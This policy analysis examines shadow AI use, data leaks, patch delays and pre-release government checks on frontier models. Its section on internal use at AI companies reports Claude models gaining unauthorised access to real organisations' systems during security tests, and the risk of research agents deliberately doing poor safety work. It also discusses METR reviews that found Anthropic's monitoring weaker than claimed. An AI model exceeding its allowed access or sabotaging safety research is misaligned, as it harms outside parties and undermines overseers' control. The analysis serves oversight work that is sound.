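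KPMG in Canada (2025), a consultancy that advises governments on AI, found that only 22% of Canadian public sector organisations had adopted AI, and that half of the public servants who used it in their jobs relied on public tools. For a European Commission (2026) study of generative AI in public administrations, researchers conducted 31 interviews across eight administrations and found that officials often experimented informally with commercial tools. Interviewees reported productivity gains but worried about over-reliance and losing skills. The study is too small to show how many officials use these tools.

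### Office staff

The figures for office workers vary widely, and most come from companies with products or services to sell. Microsoft sells an approved assistant, PagerDuty software for IT departments, and Thomson Reuters AI tools for lawyers and accountants. The computer maker Lenovo ran the survey in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*, and the careers website Resume Now ran the one in HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*. The largest study, by the University of Melbourne with KPMG, covered 48,000 people worldwide. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about software that finds unapproved AI agents on company computers, summarises that study's results.

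| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resume Now, in HRD | 1,020 workers, May 2026 | Using AI tools they had found themselves for work | 76% |
| Microsoft | UK employees | Ever using unapproved consumer AI at work | 71% (51% weekly) |
| PagerDuty | 1,250 non-IT office professionals at large companies | Using AI at work although company policy did not allow it | 66% |
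| Melbourne and KPMG, in *Detecting Shadow AI* | Employees among 48,000 people, 2025 | Using AI in ways that break their employer's policy | 44% |
| Thomson Reuters | Professionals in many industries, 2026 | Using AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned | 34% (about 27% in government) |
| Lenovo, in Help Net Security | 6,000 employees of large organisations | Using AI outside the IT department's control | 20–33% |

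Much of the spread between surveys comes from how they word their questions. Someone whose employer has no AI policy can use "personally sourced" tools without breaking any rule, so Resume Now's 76% includes people who did nothing forbidden. Asking about any past use also produces a higher number than asking about weekly use. Concealment lowers the figures, since 61% of employees in the Melbourne study had avoided revealing when they used AI. A third of staff is a reasonable guess for regular unapproved use in large organisations, but it is not a measurement.

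Some employers don't know whether their staff use unapproved AI. *Organisations lose sight of employee AI use, report finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey of 750 business leaders by the software company AvePoint, in which 17.6% of organisations could not tell whether staff were using unapproved generative AI, up from 6.3% a year earlier. For AI agents the figure was 21.1%. One reason may be that ordinary office software now includes AI, so a word processor can gain a language model after an organisation has approved it. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a review of the problem in critical infrastructure, lists AI features embedded in a company's existing platforms among the uses that escape oversight.

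### Patients and general chatbots

Patients can ask a chatbot about their health without anyone's permission. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT health questions, and that seven in ten of these conversations took place outside normal clinic hours. The best-known independent figure comes from a 2024 poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, which found that about one adult in six used chatbots for health information at least once a month.

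In the same month as its report, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate part of the app where users can connect their medical records and fitness data. Anthropic added similar connections to Claude a few days later. OpenAI says its product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, which helps keep it outside medical device rules.

A randomised trial suggests that ordinary people get much less out of these models than the models' medical knowledge would predict. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, writing in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. Some used one of three language models, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about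 95% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, and chose the right level of care in fewer than 45%. Neither result was better than the comparison group's.

The 2024 models in this trial already had the medical knowledge. The failures came in the conversation, when participants left out important details or missed the model's correct suggestion. Current models are far more capable and may ask better questions, but a higher score on a medical exam would not show that they do.

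Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch, using 60 written cases. It did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes, but across all emergencies it recommended less urgent care than doctors thought necessary in 52% of cases. It sometimes advised people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two. The study did not test real conversations, and OpenAI has released several better models since.

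Someone who wants to describe a new symptom to a chatbot has only unreviewed ones to choose from, because cleared products such as UpDoc's insulin software are narrow and don't answer most health questions. The FDA may test whether a generative medical device can recognise an emergency, but a general chatbot can go on sale without such a test.

### What is lost outside approval

The loss from using unapproved AI depends on what the approval would have covered. A medical device review requires at least some evidence that the product does its stated job. A GP who asks ChatGPT for possible diagnoses has no such evidence for that use beyond general benchmarks and personal experience. People who use unapproved office chatbots lose less, because a security authorisation doesn't check whether the answers are right. The approved version of ChatGPT is about as likely to make an error when summarising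 a report for a civil servant as the public version of the same model.

Data protection is the larger loss for office work. According to Fortune, ChatGPT Mil keeps its data inside the military's environment and does not use it to train models. On a consumer account, how data is handled depends on the developer's policy and the user's settings. ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, reports that 43% of 6,500 people surveyed in seven countries said they shared sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge.

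Using personal chatbot accounts also leaves gaps in official records. Federal law requires Defense Department staff to retain these records, and the department bans outside messaging systems for official business, with few exceptions. If an official works out a decision in a personal account, the department has no copy for an auditor or court to examine.

Mistakes are also less likely to be reported to anyone who could learn from them. No recall database covers a wrong diagnosis that a doctor got from a public chatbot. A doctor who reported one might have to admit breaking the practice's rules. The developer, which could fix the fault, may never hear of it.

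Responsibility for an accident also becomes less clear, because nobody has vouched for the tool or accepted its risk. A doctor who uses a consumer chatbot for diagnosis will find it hard to blame a company that never offered the chatbot for that purpose.

### A spreadsheet of flood victims

The best-documented incident happened in Australia. After floods in 2022, New South Wales set up a programme to buy back, raise or repair flood-prone homes, run by the NSW Reconstruction Authority. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary employee of the authority uploaded a spreadsheet of applicants' details to ChatGPT. It had more than 12,000 rows and included names, addresses, dates of birth and some sensitive personal information.

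iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* reports that the authority told the public months later, on a public holiday, and at first estimated that the upload had exposed the data of up to 3,000 people. Times News Group's *NSW authority’s AI breach exposes 2000+ locals* gives the confirmed number as 2,031. NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach* says officials had no evidence that any of the information had become public but could not rule it out. A year after the upload, the authority still listed the exposure as "ongoing". It has since added safeguards against such uploads and given staff clearer guidance.

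The authority did not explain in its public notice why the employee uploaded the file or whether staff had an approved alternative. The incident shows the harm unapproved use can do, but it is not evidence that slow approval caused the upload. The same evidence is missing for the Dutch city of Eindhoven, which reported a leak after employees put residents' and colleagues' data into public AI tools. *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026) attributes that leak to ignorance and convenience.

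Detection depends heavily on where the upload happens. In summer 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of CISA, the US federal cyber defence agency, put sensitive contracting documents into public ChatGPT. This set off automated security warnings, according to the Politico article reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Report 6832* (2026). No warning would have gone off if he had copied the text into his own phone. IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* reports that CISA said he had a temporary exception to its default block on ChatGPT, so this use was not strictly unapproved.

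Estimates of the total cost are rough. *Detecting Shadow AI* summarises IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, which found that one in five organisations had suffered a breach because of shadow AI, and that organisations with a lot of shadow AI paid $670,000 more per breach on average. IBM sells security services, and organisations that cannot control their staff's chatbots may have other security weaknesses that make their breaches more expensive.

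### Does supplying an approved tool stop it?

The evidence most often cited to show that people use unapproved AI because they lack approved tools is partly circular. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026*, which Google sponsored, covers 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Its researchers scored workplaces on "enablement", meaning access to approved tools and support. In low-scoring workplaces, 64% of enthusiastic AI users had used personal logins and 70% had used AI without their manager knowing. But the researchers also lowered a workplace's score when its staff used personal tools, so some link between low scores and personal logins was guaranteed.

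Another of its findings avoids that problem and suggests that delay holds back some use. In the same low-scoring workplaces, a third of the people who used AI at home never used it at work. The samples were small, about 300 people per country from online panels according to Public First's *Methodology*, but the result is plausible because some people do wait for permission.

Many people use outside tools even when they have an approved one. In the Melbourne study, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so at least 12% used both. The minimum overlap is larger in Resume Now's survey, where 76% of respondents had used tools they found themselves, but only 52% got either no AI tools from their employer or only free public ones. At least 24% of all respondents, or half of those whose employer supplied something better, had therefore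 also used tools they found themselves, though some may have stopped when the approved tool arrived.

The best before-and-after data come from Netskope, whose security software monitors its customers' network traffic. Its 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report* found that the share of generative AI users on personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% in a year, while the share on employer-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%. This suggests that supplying a tool works, at least in part. But the report also found that the number of users in the average organisation tripled, which would mean about 80% more people were using personal accounts than a year before (3 × 47 = 141, against 78). Company accounts seem to have attracted many new users without reducing the number on personal accounts. Netskope also cannot see what employees do on their own phones.

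A rival explanation is that people use consumer tools because they are better. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* attributes the practice mainly to approved tools that fall short of what employees need. The Pentagon official who thinks Claude at home is many times faster than government systems would agree. Fortune (2025) describes an MIT study in which only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions, while employees in over 90% of companies regularly used personal tools, often with better returns than the company's own projects. This comparison exaggerates the gap because a few enthusiasts are enough to put a company in the 90%. The study was also small, based partly on interviews with people at 52 organisations.

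In a Wolters Kluwer survey, 45% of health staff who had used unapproved tools said their main reason was to work faster, and 24% said the tools did more than the approved ones. Among providers, 26% were curious or experimenting. The wish to work faster fits both explanations, since an unapproved tool can be faster than a poor approved tool or than no tool at all. The answer that unapproved tools did more supports the view that consumer tools are better, but only about a quarter of users gave it.

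Some people may also use personal accounts to hide their use of AI. In a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Approved systems usually keep logs that a manager could read, so someone who worries about looking lazy or replaceable has a reason to stay on a personal account, however good the approved tool is.

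GenAI.mil ought to be the best test of whether approved AI reduces unapproved use, because the Pentagon opened one platform to nearly its whole workforce on a single day. Yet nobody has published a count of unapproved use before or after the launch. The counterintelligence warning in June came six months after the launch, when much of the workforce was already using the platform, so at least some officials thought unapproved use had continued. *Small Purchases, Big Risks*, an analysis of AI in government by the research firm Forrester, similarly concludes that shadow AI continues in public bodies generally, even where authorised tools are available.

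Private use may also have helped the approved platform. Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael said staff arrived at GenAI.mil already familiar with chatbots from outside work, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. The department later advertised ChatGPT Mil as a "familiar commercial experience".

The Pentagon could still test whether an approved substitute is enough for staff who want a particular chatbot. Its network logs should show how often staff tried to reach public chatbots in the months before December 2025, after Gemini arrived, and after ChatGPT was added. If visits to ChatGPT's public site fell only after the last of these changes, that would suggest the substitute was not enough. The logs would not include traffic on personal phones, so the department would also need an anonymous survey.

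## Which AI dangers do not depend on institutional adoption?

Some of the dangers that most worry safety researchers hardly depend on what a hospital, an airline or an army has approved. These include accidents inside AI companies, crime, cyberattacks and the use of AI by rival states. The people using the model in these cases do not need permission from the institutions that may be harmed. Slow approval can even make a cyberattack more damaging, because an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may take months to install a security fix.

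Critics object that sector approvals come too late and in the wrong place. A developer may have used a model for research for months, and the public may have used it for weeks, before a ministry starts reviewing it. A hospital that rejects a chatbot protects its patients from the chatbot's mistakes, but a ransomware gang can still use the same chatbot to attack the hospital.

### Inside the companies that build the models

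An AI company has a negative access lag because its staff use a model before the public can. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the company's models as of 15 July, when the most capable was an unreleased one that Anthropic calls Model 2.

No company seems to publish a full account of how it uses such models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticisms by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who says Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this ordinary business. The figure does not separate released models from unreleased ones.

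*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Growth in computing did not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

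That estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, on which AI may improve faster than on open-ended work. If the pace has doubled, every institution with an unchanged adoption lag is now falling about twice as far behind.

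Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public learned of the difference only because Anthropic had let METR read both versions.

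Internal use is dangerous mainly because research agents can work on the company's code, its computing clusters and the training of the next model. A misaligned agent with that access could, for example, deliberately do poor work on safety research. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from customers' use "unlikely compared with internal usage" when the company knows about the misalignment or the misalignment appears only in certain situations. By this assessment, the greater danger from such misalignment comes from internal use, which happens without any outside institution's approval.

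### What METR concluded about the risk

On 20 October, METR published a review of that assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so their conclusion offers less reassurance about more capable models.

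They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its internal monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had already raised its own rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document.

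The review was light. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they checked the company's argument without inspecting its systems. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change.

METR reached similar verdicts on automated research. In May, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. That evidence included a small staff survey in which the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of public reports of the model automating a field. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models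 might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The FAA would send back an aircraft maker's safety case if it were probably right but poorly supported, whereas METR can only publish its opinion.

### Harm with no customer involved

Models have already affected outsiders during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. One incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed it in its first search and found it in August while gathering records to share with METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as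 serious.

A similar incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice, which it has since changed.

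None of these tests needed a purchase decision, a security authorisation or a certificate. Anthropic itself reviews a model before deploying it internally, so the approver works for the organisation that wants to use the system, as with a Pentagon ATO. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it gives no official the power to refuse that use. Calvin also objects that Anthropic added a second, weaker safety framework that has "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Amodei answered that the company needs flexibility.

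### Crime

Criminals use whatever tools they can get. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters used AI to imitate senior colleagues. Arup's rules on buying AI did not affect which tools the fraudsters chose.

Approval requirements affect AI voice fraud only through the victim's defences. A bank has to validate a new fraud detection model before relying on it, while a fraudster can switch to a better voice generator immediately.

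Developers can do more by closing accounts and screening requests with classifiers, smaller models trained to recognise dangerous requests. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei said that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. But ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which it had not noticed at the time, and revised its rating for chemical and biological risks as a result. Classifiers also protect only models that run on the developer's servers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy without the classifiers, and no regulator can recall it.

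### Why slow approval can make cyberattacks worse

When a software maker publishes a security fix, it also tells attackers roughly where the flaw was. Users then have to install the fix before somebody works out how to exploit the flaw. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that attackers took 63 days on average to do so in 2018–19 and only five in 2023. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations needed about 55 days to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but together they suggest that many systems stay vulnerable for weeks after attacks begin.

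AI can help attackers move faster without any institution adopting it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80–90% of the work. The group needed only accounts, which take minutes to open. An agency that wanted to use the same model for defence would have had to find a contract to buy it through and issue an authorisation to operate.

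In a hypothetical case, the maker of a hospital infusion pump publishes a fix for a security flaw, and the hospital takes 60 days to test it and find a time when each pump is free. If attackers need 30 days to exploit the flaw, the pumps are exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the exposure rises to 58 days, so a delay that was tolerable in 2019 can become dangerous even though the hospital is no slower than before.

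The October 2026 emergency in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, shows how fast the race between attackers and defenders can be. On 21 October, PHP's developers released urgent fixes for two critical flaws, which The Next Web reported that security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, SC Media UK reported, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks.

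This result was encouraging for defenders. Researchers using AI found the flaws before criminals are known to have found them, and website owners could install the fix or restrict their sites without asking a regulator. Hospitals cannot respond as freely, because staff still need patient monitors during a security emergency.

### How slowly hospitals and aircraft update

The best-documented medical case is WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world on 12 May 2017. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw 59 days earlier, and the technical agency of the National Health Service (NHS) had told hospitals to install it. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts and infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the total. Most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows for which the fix was available.

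Approval requirements contributed little to that failure, since no regulator had to clear updates to office computers. Some equipment, such as scanners, was harder to protect because the manufacturer controlled the software and trusts could not update it themselves. The FBI warned American hospitals in 2022 that medical hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years. It cited research finding known critical flaws in 53% of hospitals' connected devices.

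The FDA has tried to keep its own procedures from delaying security fixes. Manufacturers usually need no new clearance for a change that only strengthens security, and 2016 guidance encourages them to distribute a fix within 60 days of learning about a serious flaw. That was fast for medical equipment, but it is 12 times as long as attackers needed on average in 2023.

Aviation can fix software faults quickly when it has an older version to return to. In November 2025, Airbus and EASA found that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data on some A320-family jets. About 6,000 aircraft needed work before flying normally again, but most only had to return to earlier software, which took a few hours. Within three days, fewer than 100 were still waiting. Airlines could use the earlier software because regulators had already certified it. Going back would not fix a security hole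 present in every version.

A new fix takes longer, so airlines may have to work around the fault. In 2015 the FAA learned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its electrical power if its generators' control units had been running continuously for 248 days. It ordered airlines to switch the power off and on at regular intervals while Boeing wrote new software. Neither of these cases was an attack, and a public workaround gives much less protection against an attacker than a repair does.

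Regulators can reduce the danger by treating security fixes differently from new functions, as the FDA does. This is harder for learned aircraft functions because each retrained version needs new assurance.

### Rival states

US approvals bind only US buyers. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on Llama, a model whose weights the American company Meta had published. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce that in China.

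There is some evidence that China is not adopting military AI quickly, which weakens the argument from supporters of speed that every month of testing in Washington gives Beijing an advantage. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviewed Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare and found Chinese defence experts worried about data, networks and whether they could trust the systems. If both armies are slow, delay puts each at less of a disadvantage than it seems to. Testing also has military value, because a weapon that fails in battle gives no advantage.

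An approval process can keep a faulty system away from a country's own troops, but it has no influence on what a rival deploys. Tools such as limits on chip exports, protection against theft of model weights, and agreements between governments might have some influence.

### Does harm need deployment?

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer these concerns with their view that harm arises at deployment. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they argue that people could still intervene even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on an AI system's abilities lie outside it and a better technical design would not remove them. A model that designs a superior successor still needs chips, data, money and people willing to give it access.

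Their original essay argues for defences against misuse outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, so email filters and secure accounts are better places to stop the fraud. The PHP emergency supports this view, since the danger depended on how many sites remained unrepaired. The British institute's response to its testing incident, leaving internet access off by default, also supports it. That limit is outside the model and would have prevented the incident's effects whatever the model was trying to do.

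Narayanan and Kapoor's position that limits belong at deployment is weaker for AI companies' internal use, partly because it is unclear what counts as deployment. An AI company's own researchers face few of the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere. They know the tool better than anyone, tests catch many mistakes in code, and nobody outside the company has to approve the work. Even if limits do belong at deployment, they would have to apply inside the company to address this danger.

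They also say that controlling AI without perfect alignment is possible and does not seem particularly hard. METR's October review is evidence against that, at least at one company, because the reviewers took more comfort from the models' limited abilities than from the controls. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic told Congress that the configuration mistake explained the four testing incidents better than "misaligned goals", and later backed away from that claim. Better containment is enough if the mistake was the whole cause, but if the models' own behaviour contributed, the containment has to hold against systems that are becoming more capable.

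### The case that automated research changes the picture

People who expect rapid automation of AI research think institutions will have no time to use these points of control. If AI doubles the speed of research, better models arrive sooner and may speed it up further. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in 2026 to join METR, fears that progress could go "from merely fast to uncontrollable". In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he adds that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety. On this view, a system far more capable than its makers could exist inside a company before most institutions had finished approving its predecessors.

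Forecasts based on this view have shortened quickly. AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), co-author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

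The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, also forecast a harder milestone, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers. All its authors now think this will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author who expected it soonest had put the chance of it happening before 2029 at 50%. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

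The main evidence for the industry-wide forecast is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. This is presumably METR's estimate for Anthropic, published five days earlier, which puts the speedup anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Even a doubled pace would not yet be a loop in which each gain produces a larger one. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that the field was nowhere close to self-improving AI.

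In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a set of predictions for the following five years. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that he got the social effects largely wrong, which he conceded. Research might likewise become automated about when the group expects, while most institutions change much more slowly. That would be reassuring about the economy, but much less so about the dangers that start inside an AI company or with an attacker.

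### A government check before release

One answer to the objection is to examine a model before anyone outside the company can use it. The United States began doing this in June 2026, through both voluntary and mandatory measures.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to design a framework, according to *Harden It or Ship It*, an analysis by the law firm Ward & Berry. A classified set of benchmarks determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and the government helps choose trusted partners who also get early access. Developers can decline, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Three days later, NSPM-11 directed national security agencies to get the newest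 models to their staff without delay, so a company may have to hold a model for review while preparing to deliver it quickly.

Before the framework existed, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models, citing national security. Anthropic disputed the order but took the models offline. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July, 19 days later.

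On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to customers whose names it had shared with officials, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. Officials were worried about the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, although OpenAI said the model had not crossed the company's own "critical" threshold for cyber risk. The White House cleared a wider launch after technical testing and talks with the company, according to Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. The wider launch was set for 9 July, 13 days after the limited one.

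These holds were far shorter than any approval in medicine or aviation, and short enough that a model was still current when it came out. It is hard to tell whether they made anyone safer. A few weeks could give software makers time to repair flaws that the model had found, which helps if the defenders are among the first users. Otherwise the delay has a downside, and OpenAI complained that such a process "keeps the best tools" from people who need them.

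A short check may also fail to show what a model can do. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The tests could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to do so. METR still judged, partly from other evidence, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

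| Danger | What a check before release can do | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use inside developers | Examine a model shortly before the public gets it | Earlier internal use, and models that the company never releases |
| Crime | Give the developer time to strengthen its filters | Models already in circulation, and developers who decline to take part |
| Cyberattack | Let defenders find and repair flaws first | Installing the repairs in hospitals and aircraft |
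| Rival states | Delay foreign access to a model that runs on American servers | Models that rivals build or have already downloaded |

The first row contains the largest gap. The 30 days count back from a release, so a developer can use a model like Anthropic's Model 2 for research as long as it likes without triggering the check. Even for released models, the check may cover only the end of the internal period. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later.

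The process is also opaque. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, told Fortune that the country now has an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Other critics warn that a government with no published criteria or appeal process could favour some companies over others. This worry is reasonable because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk a few months earlier. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were not only retaliating against one company, but outsiders cannot check their reasons. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which left the public with less information than the FDA's thin summary for UpDoc had provided.

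### Extending a check to internal use

Outsiders have begun to examine companies' internal use of AI, but only where the companies allow it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, comparing the team to bank examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. The comparison is apt because banks also approve their own models, but bank examiners have legal authority, while METR's access rests only on an agreement.

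A government could require such access, or start the 30 days when a company first uses a model internally. Officials would then need to decide what counts as a pass. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims an auditor could verify. Good scores on alignment tests may show only that training taught the models to do well on those tests. Aviation has spent seven years trying to write a standard for much simpler neural networks. The FAA's case-by-case approach may suit internal deployment better, but companies would have to publish more of the evidence than Anthropic has so far.
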